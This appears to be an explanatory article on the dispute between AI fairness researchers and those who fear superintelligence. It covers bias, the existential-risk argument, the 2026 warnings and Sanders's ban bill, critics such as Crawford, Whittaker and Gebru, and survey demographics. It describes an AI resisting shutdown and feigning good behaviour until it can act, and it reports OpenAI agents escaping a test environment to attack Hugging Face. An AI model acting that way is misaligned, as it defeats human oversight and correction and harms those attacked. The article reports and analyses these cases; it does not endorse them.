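# AI bias and the argument that fear of superintelligence reflects privilege

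## Biased AI, superintelligence and the dispute between them

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how an automated system treats social groups that disadvantages some of them. A superintelligence would be an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task; nobody has built one. Since 2016, some of the people who study algorithmic bias have argued that fear of superintelligence comes mostly from affluent white men, whom today's biased systems seldom harm. The dispute is partly about whether the danger is real and partly about attention, money and law, for which the two causes compete or seem to compete. The dispute intensified again in the autumn of 2026, when staff and heads of the leading AI companies publicly warned of catastrophe and two members of the US Congress proposed to ban superintelligence.

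### How a system becomes biased

A school district might buy software to choose twelve-year-olds for an advanced mathematics class. Engineers would fit a statistical model to past pupils' records, and the model would score each new pupil.

The records cover ten years in which nearly every place went to children from the north side of town. Many pupils on the south side arrived speaking little English, and their marks rise late and steeply. Few of the old records resemble theirs, so the model's scores for them are not much better than guesses. The records may all be accurate, but they do not represent the children the district now has to judge.

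The district wants to find the pupils who would gain most from the class, but its records don't show who they are. So the engineers have the model predict a proxy, or measurable stand-in, which is whether a teacher recommended the pupil. If teachers recommended Black children less often than white children with the same marks, the model reproduces that pattern. Deleting the column for race does little good, because a child's school and street provide much of the same information.

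If the engineers repair both faults, the scores will be fair, but the class will still be unfair because of the setting in which the district uses the scores. The district emails its offers, parents have five days to answer on a web page, and the class starts at seven in the morning, before the first bus from the south side. Next year's records will again show few south-side children in advanced mathematics, and the engineers will train the next version on those records.

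Better software would also leave the town's inequalities in place. If the south-side schools have had less money and less experienced teachers for decades, even an accurate forecast of success will rank their pupils lower. This is usually called structural inequality, meaning lasting differences in power, wealth and treatment between groups that institutions, and not only individual prejudice, produce. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in their guide to the dispute, *Views on AI aren't binary*, write that the typical critic of biased AI sees it as a symptom of such inequality, which the technology then amplifies.

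### The argument that AI could end humanity

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove would count, even if everyone survived. The worry that machines pose such a risk is old. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would at some stage take control, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument usually has three steps.

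*AI systems may surpass humans.* A brain is a physical object, and no known law of physics prevents a machine from surpassing it. The mathematician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better at it than people could design an even better machine. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and AI companies now call it recursive self-improvement. This has not fully happened. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, said on 30 November 2026 that models cannot yet build their successors without human intervention but could do so in the near future.

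*Their goals may differ from human goals.* In this argument, a goal is any outcome a system reliably acts to bring about, whether or not the system feels anything. Engineers train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some measure, rather than by writing out its goals, and the measure is only a stand-in for what they want. The school district had the same problem with its teachers' recommendations. The difficulty of getting a system to pursue what people intend is called the alignment problem, or the control problem. Bristow and colleagues count it among the root causes of harm that both sides of the dispute want to address.

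*People may be unable to correct them.* The school district can switch its software off. But a system pursuing almost any goal will achieve less of it if someone switches the system off, so a system that can foresee this has a reason to prevent the shutdown, and to behave well until it can. If it is also much better than people at planning and breaking into computers, people may not get a second chance to correct it.

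Each step has opponents. The computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody builds it in. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein rejects the argument at the start. "There is no risk superintelligence is coming," she wrote in late November 2026, as the progressive news site Common Dreams reported. Nathan Robinson, who publishes a left-wing magazine, asked in September 2026 by what mechanism AI would kill everyone on earth, a question that Phillips (2026) quotes in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*. The three steps do not answer his question, because they give a reason to expect a loss of control but leave open what would follow it. The argument also requires all three steps to be true, so it can make its conclusion no more probable than its least probable step. People who accept the argument's general form still disagree widely about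 how probable the conclusion is.

### Two research communities

Fairness research is work on discrimination and other harms that AI systems do to people now. Bristow and colleagues trace its origins to studies of algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the sociology of science and technology. Its members often call the field AI ethics or FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), which is also the name of its main conference.

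AI safety research, which its researchers also commonly call "alignment", aims to keep highly capable systems under control and prevent catastrophic misuse. The field grew out of mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, but many of its current researchers joined to reduce existential risk. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, or hold some version of longtermism, the view that the interests of far-future generations should weigh heavily in what people do today.

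None of these labels is neutral. "Ethics" is an odd name for one side, since longtermism is also an ethical view. Reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that discriminatory police software is not a safety problem for the people it affects. "Near-term" and "long-term" are also poor labels, because discrimination will continue for the foreseeable future, and Bristow and colleagues think that failures of control could do serious harm within a decade.

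According to the same account, the two groups disagree most about how likely uncontrollable AI is. AI safety researchers generally expect continued progress to make such systems possible eventually, while fairness researchers put the chance of that in the foreseeable future at close to zero. Agreeing on the probability would not end the dispute, because the groups also differ in values. Safety research leans utilitarian and aims to protect the greatest number of people, including those not yet born, whereas fairness research gives priority to people who already carry most of the burdens. Bristow and colleagues allow that differences in background and relative privilege may explain some of this difference in values, which is a milder form of the critics' argument. They also insist that the division into two camps is a caricature, since many researchers fit neither and the two sides support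 many of the same policies.

### From 2016 to the open letters

The public dispute goes back to 2016, when Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, argued in *The New York Times* that talk of superintelligent machines distracted from discrimination by existing ones. The dispute stayed mostly among specialists until 2023.

In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter cited dangers including machine-made propaganda, job losses and losing control of society. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, and several colleagues objected that the letter focused on a science-fiction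 future and ignored harms that AI companies were already causing.

The signatories of the second letter, a single sentence published on 30 May 2023, held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Gebru's complaint this time was that the executives raising the alarm had put billions into the companies that build the technology. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety hosted the statement, answered the charge of distraction by naming "systemic bias" among the urgent risks from AI and saying that societies can manage several risks at once. In October 2025 hundreds of public figures went further than either letter and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until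 there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely and public support for building it.

### The autumn of 2026

By September 2026, an incident had lent support to the warnings. In July, OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks without constant supervision) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban superintelligence (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). They unveiled the full bill on 23 September. It would also pause the development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass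 in a Republican Congress, but noted that several current employees of AI companies had endorsed it (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that British legislators were also considering a ban.

The word "superintelligence" has more than one meaning in this dispute. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. That wording would ban a machine that was only as capable as a person, which is far from what Bostrom means by the term. By 23 September they had narrowed the definition to systems that exceed human performance across most domains, while keeping a separate clause for any system capable of overpowering humanity. A day earlier, President Trump had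 told the UN General Assembly that US government documents would from now on say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. In official US documents, the phrase may therefore now refer to quite ordinary software.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, between the announcement and the unveiling, made most of the headlines. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that the people who build AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" and that this was no marketing stunt. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his post at length, along with a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed, and put the chance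 that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Coxon's account of what colleagues say in private is hearsay, and Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate. Hubinger called the risk from existing models low, and Coxon told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction", according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Both fear future systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise.

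Four days later, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, and that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had by then signed a petition asking the US government to help set the pace. In 2023, Amodei had seen little sense in a slowdown. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that he changed his mind because the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious deception and cyberattacks, while current models give far more evidence of what can go wrong.

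The old objection returned at once, this time as a dispute within the political left. Many activists see the extinction warnings as "criti-hype", a word the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined in 2021 for criticism that inflates a technology's power and so helps to sell it. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. Phillips, writing in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, replied that previous false alarms are no evidence about the current warnings, and that many of those asking for precautions are independent academics and regulators with nothing to sell. One of his examples is weaker than he suggests, because the governor of the Bank of England had warned about banking systems, not extinction.

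The warnings continued in late November. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that people could lose control of it, and protesters in London held a March Against AI Extinction. Prescod-Weinstein replied, again in Common Dreams, that the danger lies with "the technofascists" who own the software. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation to limit how fast AI systems may improve their successors, but still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Global News pointed out that Amodei himself recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

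Two days later, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) described Anthropic's delay as a halt in development, which overstates it. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January. He and the companies still disagree sharply. OpenAI has talked of raising the limits on capability step by step as safety methods improve, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, but Sanders wants a permanent ceiling.

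### The critique, claim by claim

The critics' case consists of four claims that evidence can check and an inference that rests on them.

1. The *composition claim*, a matter for surveys, is that the people who worry about superintelligence are mostly white, male and affluent.
2. The *insulation claim* is that biased AI systems seldom harm such people, which audits, health data and court cases can test.
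3. The *omission claim* is that, being insulated, they leave present discrimination out of what they count as danger, and counts of research papers give some idea whether they do.
4. The *displacement claim* is that worry about extinction takes attention, money or law away from present harms; here there are experiments, and records of funding and legislation.

The inference is that fear of superintelligence therefore reflects the privilege of those who hold it, and deserves less belief on that account.

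## What the critics argue, claim by claim

### The loudest voices

*Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, Kate Crawford's 2016 article for *The New York Times*, opens with the displacement claim. Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and others had been warning about "the singularity", the point at which machines become smarter than humans, and the warnings had attracted millions of dollars and prompted many conferences. Crawford called this a distraction from existing AI, which she said might be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the courts.

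The sentences about privilege come later. Crawford wrote that "the loudest voices debating the potential dangers of superintelligence are affluent white men", and that perhaps, for them, the biggest threat is an artificially intelligent "apex predator". For people who already face bias, "the threats are here." The statement about the loudest voices is the composition claim. The contrast between these men and people who already face bias implies the insulation claim, since it would have no point if biased software hurt affluent white men as often as it hurts anyone else. Boing Boing, a technology and culture blog, reprinted the sentences about privilege alongside its own list of algorithmic harms, ranging from sentencing and hiring to terrorist watchlists.

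Her wording is more careful than the argument people now attribute to her. She refers to the "loudest voices", meaning the people who dominate the debate, so her claim about who they are could be true of them but false of everyone else who worries about superintelligence. She uses "perhaps" to present the link between wealth and fear as a conjecture. She also doesn't deny in this passage that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous.

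The displacement claim is that fears about future AI distract researchers from the risks of systems already in use. It doesn't depend on the rest of the argument, because it requires no premise about anybody's race or income. Crawford and Calo made this claim in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature* in October 2016. *Nature*'s editors made the same argument in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public assesses catastrophic risks, quotes their demand that people stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

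### Waiting for the most privileged person

Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, worked at Google until 2019 and organised its employees against a military drone contract. Google fired Timnit Gebru in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on how AI harms marginalised people. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn that AI could destroy humanity, and he said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

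In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, Whittaker said she heard Hinton's remark as "Those aren't existential to me." Speaking as if she were Hinton, she said that he had millions of dollars and investments in many AI start-ups, so none of the present harms affected him, but that a superintelligent machine might mean men like him were no longer the most powerful entities in the world. This applies the insulation claim to Hinton and adds a motive, the fear of losing power. She offered no evidence about what Hinton fears, and he did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

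Whittaker made a more general argument to *Slate* the same year, which Belshaw quotes at length in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said AI systems already threaten or damage the lives of low-wage workers, Black people, women, disabled people and others. In her view, a threat is existential in Hinton's sense only if it also reaches the most privileged person in the world. Anyone who waits for such a threat before acting therefore implies that harms to everyone else "don't matter until they matter for that most privileged person", though Whittaker allowed that nobody may be saying this out loud. This is a version of the omission claim, but it concerns the structure of an argument, not anyone's intentions.

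Whittaker's conclusion applies only to people who think nothing short of extinction warrants action, and few of those who warn of extinction say that. Dan Hendrycks, for example, had listed systemic bias among the urgent risks. People can rank extinction first without ignoring other risks, and a threat to everyone is also a threat to low-wage workers. But if money and political attention are short, the lower-ranked risks may get none. Whittaker's argument then depends on whether concern about extinction actually draws money and attention away from other harms.

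Whittaker also doubts the danger itself. She told Fast Company that she saw no evidence that large models have "the spark of consciousness", that people can still unplug the servers, and that the threat is "largely kind of made up". Her first two points miss the argument for that danger. Its defenders don't assume that the system is conscious, and they predict that a capable enough one will resist being unplugged. Her confidence was easier to defend in 2023, when models were much weaker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment, and people could see this without settling whether the agents were conscious.

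Her complaint about who gets heard applies even if the danger is real. She said the people who raised the earliest and most specific concerns about AI were generally women, particularly Black women and other women of colour, and that they were easy to ignore. When a famous man spoke, she said, the response was "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true." She told Context, a news site, that meaningful regulation would have to come from demands by "the people who are most at risk of harm".

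### The standpoint of technology workers

Five ethicists, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), give the fullest academic version of the critique in *AI and the falling sky*. They trace much of the talk of extinction to the technology industry and to effective altruists who hold some version of longtermism. To show who belongs to these groups, they cite *Time* magazine's 2022 description of the typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a university degree, living in North America or Europe. They add that in 2021 men made up nearly three-quarters of the US science and engineering workforce, and white people close to two-thirds. These workforce figures cover everyone in those jobs, whatever they think about extinction.

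Nancy Jecker stated the insulation claim most plainly in *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the University of Washington's publicity for the paper. She said that most people in the technology industry needn't personally worry that a sexist algorithm will turn them down for a job or a loan, or that a racist one will deny them a chance of parole. Technology workers, and especially their leaders, are overwhelmingly white men without disabilities, she suggested, and this standpoint informs their ethical judgements. Her argument is that these people seldom suffer the harm and that their judgement suffers as a result, but the first could be true without the second. She was most concerned about "what's not being said", which is the omission claim.

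Jecker and colleagues connect position to judgement partly through conflicts of interest, in which a secondary interest unduly influences judgement about a primary one. Companies that profit from AI have an obvious financial conflict when they advise the public on its ethics. People in rich Western countries may also favour the concerns of their own societies without noticing. The financial conflict is harder to connect with fear of extinction, because a company that sells AI would normally want its customers to feel safe. One proposed link is the "criti-hype" theory, according to which frightening claims advertise the product.

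Their other argument concerns what they call positionality, the social position from which someone speaks. The philosopher William MacAskill asks his readers to imagine living through every human life, past and future, and to consider what they would then want people to do today. Jecker and colleagues object that a small, uniform group is claiming to speak for all humanity and is reasoning in a characteristically Western way, by impartially adding up well-being. They contrast this with the African ethic of *ubuntu*, which permits some partiality towards people living now and may condemn imposing sacrifices on one person to help many. *A Sleight of Hand* (2024), a commentary in the same journal, argues more bluntly that longtermist calculations let uncertain benefits to future people outweigh concrete harms to living ones, and that the results often suit the people doing the calculating.

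Longtermists have made the same charge against their critics. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Jecker and colleagues quote, holds that people who put the present first privilege "a tiny minority of humans" over the majority yet to be born. Jecker and colleagues answer, in part, that people who never come to exist are not wronged by that. This may be right, but it deals only with the unborn. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger fear that everyone alive could die within about a decade, and a person who gives future generations no weight can share that fear. Objections to longtermism therefore do not address much of the worry of 2026.

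The same five ethicists address displacement in a shorter piece, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, where they ask, "Why worry about algorithmic bias when we face a robot apocalypse?" They theorize that talk of annihilation makes smaller harms look trivial by comparison, a psychological claim that experiments can test. In its account of their work, the university goes further and says that technology leaders with a financial stake in AI know that stoking fear of a distant calamity can overshadow AI's present harms. That accusation about motive needs separate evidence.

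Jecker and colleagues conclude that people should take the risk of extinction from AI seriously alongside other concerns, and they recommend ordinary precautions such as a safety culture and preparation for crises. Their opening, however, suggests that the risk is unreal. They begin with a Buddhist tale in which a fruit falls on a hare, the hare wrongly concludes that the earth is ending, and the other animals join a stampede until a lion tells them not to be afraid.

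The critics ask for a proportionate response to AI. To them, it seems inconsistent to halt AI because it might end humanity while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections, which they assume are at least as likely to become existential threats. They give no estimate to support that assumption. Someone who accepted it could also be consistent by doing more about the other threats rather than less about AI.

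### Fear of being outranked

Other critics have tried to explain where the fear comes from. The Cambridge philosopher Stephen Cave traces the history of the word "intelligence" in *Intelligence*, a 2017 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, and at greater length in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020). Aristotle held that reason marks out those who should rule, which in practice meant educated men ruling over women and slaves. The idea mattered less during the centuries when rulers claimed their power from God or from their ancestors. Europeans revived it from the seventeenth century to justify conquest, arguing that peoples they judged less intelligent were unfit to govern themselves or their land.

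Psychologists later put numbers on intelligence. Francis Galton, who coined the term "eugenics", wanted to discourage people he considered mentally inferior from having children. In France, Alfred Binet devised a test in 1905 to find pupils who needed special teaching, and American eugenicists turned it into a way of ranking everybody. In 1923, Carl Brigham used US Army recruits' test results to rank "races" by intelligence. He also created the SAT, the American university entrance test, and later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless.

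Cave uses this history to explain the fear. People used to believing that the cleverest belong at the top of society should expect "bigger-brained robots" to send them to the bottom. In the 2020 paper he adds that because intelligence is associated with the professional class, debate about AI is steered towards the concerns of people at the top of the hierarchy and away from those already at the margins. This is a version of both the omission and displacement claims. He presents these ideas as lines of enquiry and takes no position on whether the science of general intelligence is sound.

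If this explanation is right, surveys should find that people who think intelligence confers a right to rule fear superintelligence more than people who don't. But they might instead fear it less, since someone who believes the cleverest should rule might welcome a cleverer ruler. The history Cave recounts also suggests another source for the fear. He quotes a historian on how Europeans used the supposed backwardness of the Tasmanians to excuse exterminating them. A person whose ancestors were on the losing side of such an encounter has reason to fear a technologically superior power, even if that person has never been at the top of any hierarchy.

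The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar diagnosis but uses it to dismiss the danger. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him as saying that stories of an AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Intelligence is the ability to attain goals, and the goals come from elsewhere, so Pinker sees no reason why a clever robot would want to depose its masters. Bostrom agrees that intelligence and goals are separate but draws the opposite conclusion, because almost any goal gives an AI an incentive to avoid being switched off, even without an alpha-male psychology. Cave does not go as far as Pinker, since his 2017 essay only ranks "natural stupidity" above artificial intelligence as a risk.

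### A eugenic ancestry

In *The TESCREAL bundle*, published in April 2024, Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres also traced the worry to the same eugenicists, but through seven overlapping movements that they grouped under the acronym TESCREAL. Transhumanists want to improve human beings through technology, and extropians were an early and especially optimistic branch of them. Singularitarians expect an intelligence explosion, and cosmists hope to spread intelligence through the universe. Rationalists are an online community devoted to clearer reasoning, and many of them worry about AI. The last two movements are effective altruism and longtermism.

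Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share founders and ideas that go back to twentieth-century eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", also led the British Eugenics Society. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) builds on this work and stresses the movements' common reliance on the eugenicists' idea of intelligence as something IQ measures.

The theory explains the fear of extinction and the hope of paradise as two halves of a quasi-religious belief. Any technology powerful enough to create paradise could also destroy humanity, so people who expect the first will dread the second. On this account, the dread gives them a reason to build superintelligence before somebody less careful does, rather than a reason to stop. It also takes attention from the people whom AI companies are harming in the meantime. Gebru and Torres are therefore making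 the omission and displacement claims, but their argument is about where the ideas came from, so a survey finding that most worried people were women would not refute it.

Torres also attacks the definition of existential risk. For many longtermists, the future that humanity might lose is a vast technological utopia. In *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, written for the news site Truthdig, Torres asks who would care about losing that utopia if it is not worth having. Torres thinks pursuing it would almost certainly be catastrophic for most people, and that the harm has already begun. For example, a company OpenAI hired to help filter its training data paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. The attack on the definition is limited, because a person can find the cosmic utopia absurd and still object to the death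 of everyone now alive.

Several writers have objected to the genealogy as a whole:

- Ozy Brennan, in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, accused Gebru and Torres of treating quite different philosophies as one movement and of taking thought experiments out of context.
- Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalists' main website, said he had never met a cosmist.
- Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a think tank that is itself sympathetic to transhumanism, called the bundle a conspiracy theory that joins groups with incompatible beliefs.
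- The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks it highly polemical and says it ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit. Torres answered that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder.

Habryka's and Brennan's objections carry less weight than the others, since both speak for communities under attack, and members of a movement can inherit ideas from people they have never heard of. Lazar's objection is harder to answer. Alan Turing expected machines to take control decades before anyone called themselves an extropian, an effective altruist or a longtermist, and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to worry about it after careers in mainstream computer science. The bundle also includes both people who want to build superintelligence as fast as possible and people who want to ban it, so membership can't explain why someone favors a ban instead.

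### Whose harm counts as catastrophe

In 2023, interviewers asked two of the scientists who were warning of extinction about the present harms of AI, and both answered by comparing the scale of the threats. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told *Democracy Now!* that extinction was not something in the very distant future, and that "once we're all extinct" all the other issues "cease to even matter". Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that machines replacing humans as "the apex intelligence" would be a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Silva and Oduro quote both as evidence of what the safety movement leaves out, but they omit the end of Hinton's sentence, where he said that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent action.

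The argument from scale multiplies the size of a harm by its probability. About eight billion people are alive, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting future generations. A person need not be rich or white to find that number alarming. At one in a billion, however, the expected toll is eight, and we have no statistics to show which figure is nearer the truth. On this point Jecker and colleagues quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most alarmed about AI, who wrote that actuarial tables exist for asteroid strikes but not for AI catastrophe. Tegmark's version has the further problem that, even though extinction would end present harms such as AI bias, that is no reason to neglect them now.

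Silva and Oduro answer that scale isn't a neutral measure, because somebody first has to decide what counts as a catastrophe. They take their theory from the Jamaican writer Sylvia Wynter, who argued in 2003 that the modern West treats one kind of person as the definition of a human being. She calls this figure "Man", who is white, Western, propertied and above all rational. Christian societies had defined themselves by distinctions such as mortal and immortal. Secular Europe replaced these with a distinction between the human and the subhuman, and placed Black and Indigenous people on the lower side, which served to justify slavery and colonial rule. Since then, Wynter holds, societies have protected the well-being of Man as though it were that of all humanity.

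Silva and Oduro apply this theory to AI, arguing that the definition of safety determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts merely as bias. This is the most ambitious version of the omission claim. They think the concept of safety itself excludes racism, not that individual researchers have forgotten about it. On their reading of Wynter, anti-Blackness is itself a catastrophe, because it helped to reorganise land, labour and knowledge across the world for the benefit of a small elite.

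Their most concrete evidence, apart from a count of research papers, comes from the rules leading AI companies have written for themselves. These rules set capability thresholds at which a company must add safeguards, mainly against biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for racial discrimination, however widespread. Silva and Oduro name two exceptions. Nvidia's rules require an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere's rules cover discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

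A defender of the usual definition can reply that it excludes any harm to only part of humanity, whoever the victims are. A disaster that killed every Norwegian would not be an existential risk either, while a worldwide racial caste system that nobody could ever abolish would be. But a rule can apply to everyone and still disadvantage some, as the school district's five-day deadline did. If the excluded harms fall mostly on the same groups, a field that studies only existential risks will do little for those groups. Other institutions could study the excluded harms, but Silva and Oduro do not think AI ethics has done that well either.

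### Denying the danger or disputing its priority

Pinker and Chanda Prescod-Weinstein deny that superintelligence is a danger, and Whittaker comes close to denying it. Jecker and colleagues dispute only how much priority the danger should get, which is all that Crawford's and Cave's arguments require. Torres rejects the usual account of why extinction would be so bad and substitutes a different catastrophe. Critics often move between these positions within a single interview, as Whittaker did, but each position requires different support.

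Critics who deny the danger don't need the displacement claim, because money spent on an imaginary threat is wasted even if fairness research loses nothing. They do have to show which step of the argument for the danger fails, and the income of the people who believe it can't show that. Critics who dispute only the priority can accept every step, but their case depends mostly on the displacement claim. If work on extinction takes nothing from work on discrimination, their remaining complaints are about who gets heard and what should count as safety. New evidence also affects the two positions differently. The attack on Hugging Face made it harder to deny the danger outright, but Silva and Oduro could accept that superintelligence may kill everyone and change very little of what they wrote.

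## Surveys of who worries about superintelligence

Crawford described the loudest voices on superintelligence as privileged, and Jecker and colleagues said the same of technology workers and effective altruists, but many people who repeat the claim apply it to anyone who takes the danger seriously. Members of an organised movement, AI researchers and the general public may have quite different demographics.

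Crawford's version of the argument is the easiest to check. The warnings that made headlines in the autumn of 2026 came from people such as Coxon, Hubinger, Amodei, Wang and Sanders, who are all men, and some of whom are very rich. But many of the most vocal critics of these warnings are also men, including Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, so a list of famous names mostly shows who gets heard in technology and politics.

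### Effective altruists and rationalists

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, surveys the movement every year or two. It can't draw a random sample because nobody has a list of effective altruists. In *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, the organisers invited anyone engaged with the movement, "however loosely", and provided a link to share. The survey had 2,078 respondents. The organisers suspect that less committed members were less likely to reply, so the results probably represent the more committed members better.

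Of those who answered the questions on race and gender, 75 percent were white and 68.8 percent were men. Asian respondents were the next largest racial group, at 10.3 percent. The white share has fallen from 83.4 percent in 2018, but the male share has barely changed. About 40 percent fewer people answered in 2024 than in 2022, so some of the recent change may come from who stopped responding. Recent joiners include a higher proportion of women than early joiners. Either the movement now recruits more women, or women leave sooner than men, which makes older cohorts more male over time.

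*EA Survey 2024* reports that there were about two men for every respondent of another gender across regions, while the racial mix varied considerably by location.

The movement is 75 percent white and 69 percent male, but it doesn't follow that most of its members are white men, let alone affluent ones. The share who are both white and male could be anywhere from 44 to 69 percent. If race and gender are unrelated within the movement, that share is about 52 percent, and the share who are also affluent is very likely below half.

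It is hard to tell how many of them are affluent, because the 2024 survey had no question about income. One member asked the organisers to add one, pointing out that advice to take an unconventional job or pledge a large donation means something different to a person without savings. The organisers agreed that the question would be interesting.

Of the 1,652 respondents who named a university, almost 80 percent had attended one ranked in the world's top 200, and almost 30 percent one in the top 25. This suggests a privileged group, since such universities take many of their students from well-off families. But where people studied is weak evidence of their present income, and 23 percent of respondents were still students.

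The average respondent to surveys of effective altruists was 27 in 2014 and 32 in 2024, so *Time*'s description of the typical effective altruist as a man in his twenties is now out of date on age.

Rationalists appear to be whiter still, though the sample is small and limited to readers who chose to fill in a long questionnaire. In the *2022 Survey Results* from LessWrong, their main website, 148 of the about 179 people who answered the question (82.7 percent) described themselves as white and not Hispanic. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, had an average age of 37.6 in 2025, compared with 50 for American adults, according to *the general social survey and the acx survey*.

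A more basic limitation of all these surveys as evidence for the critique is that they use effective altruists and rationalists as a proxy for people who fear superintelligence. The totals include many effective altruists who care mainly about malaria or factory farming. If the members who put AI first were no whiter and no more male than those who put malaria first, the movement's make-up would reflect how people come to join it rather than fear of superintelligence.

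### The choice of comparison group

Men make up 68.8 percent of the movement and about half of all adults. A ratio of representation divides a group's share of one population by its share of another, so a ratio of 1 means the shares match. Here the ratio is 68.8 divided by 50, or roughly 1.4, so the movement has about 40 percent more men than a random group of adults of the same size.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, polled 272 specialists in AI risk, of whom 68.4 percent were men. They note that men gave 90 percent of the responses in some surveys of the field. Jecker and colleagues' figure for the share of men in the US science and engineering workforce falls between these two.

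| Comparison group | Share of men | Ratio for the movement |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | about 50% | 1.4 |
| Panel of Saeri and colleagues | 68.4% | 1.0 |
| US science and engineering workforce, 2021 | nearly 75% | 0.9 |
| Some surveys of AI researchers | 90% | 0.8 |

The same 68.8 percent therefore makes men over-represented in the movement, or under-represented, or neither.

Which row to use depends on what the critic wants to show. Jecker and colleagues object that a small, uniform group claims to speak for all humanity. For that objection, the group should be compared with humanity as a whole, and the objection is right. It would be more obviously right about race, since most of the world's people are not white.

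Testing the argument that privilege *produces* the fear requires a different comparison, with people who know the technology equally well but don't share the fear. If unworried AI researchers are at least as likely to be men, then being a man doesn't explain the worry. The figures on gender don't support the critic's argument, and those on race support it only slightly. White people made up close to two-thirds of the US science and engineering workforce, and their share of the movement is about 1.1 times that. But the movement's members live in many countries, so the US workforce is a poor benchmark for them.

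### AI researchers

AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, has run three surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. The third, published in January 2024, had 2,778 respondents. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, at 5 percent or more.

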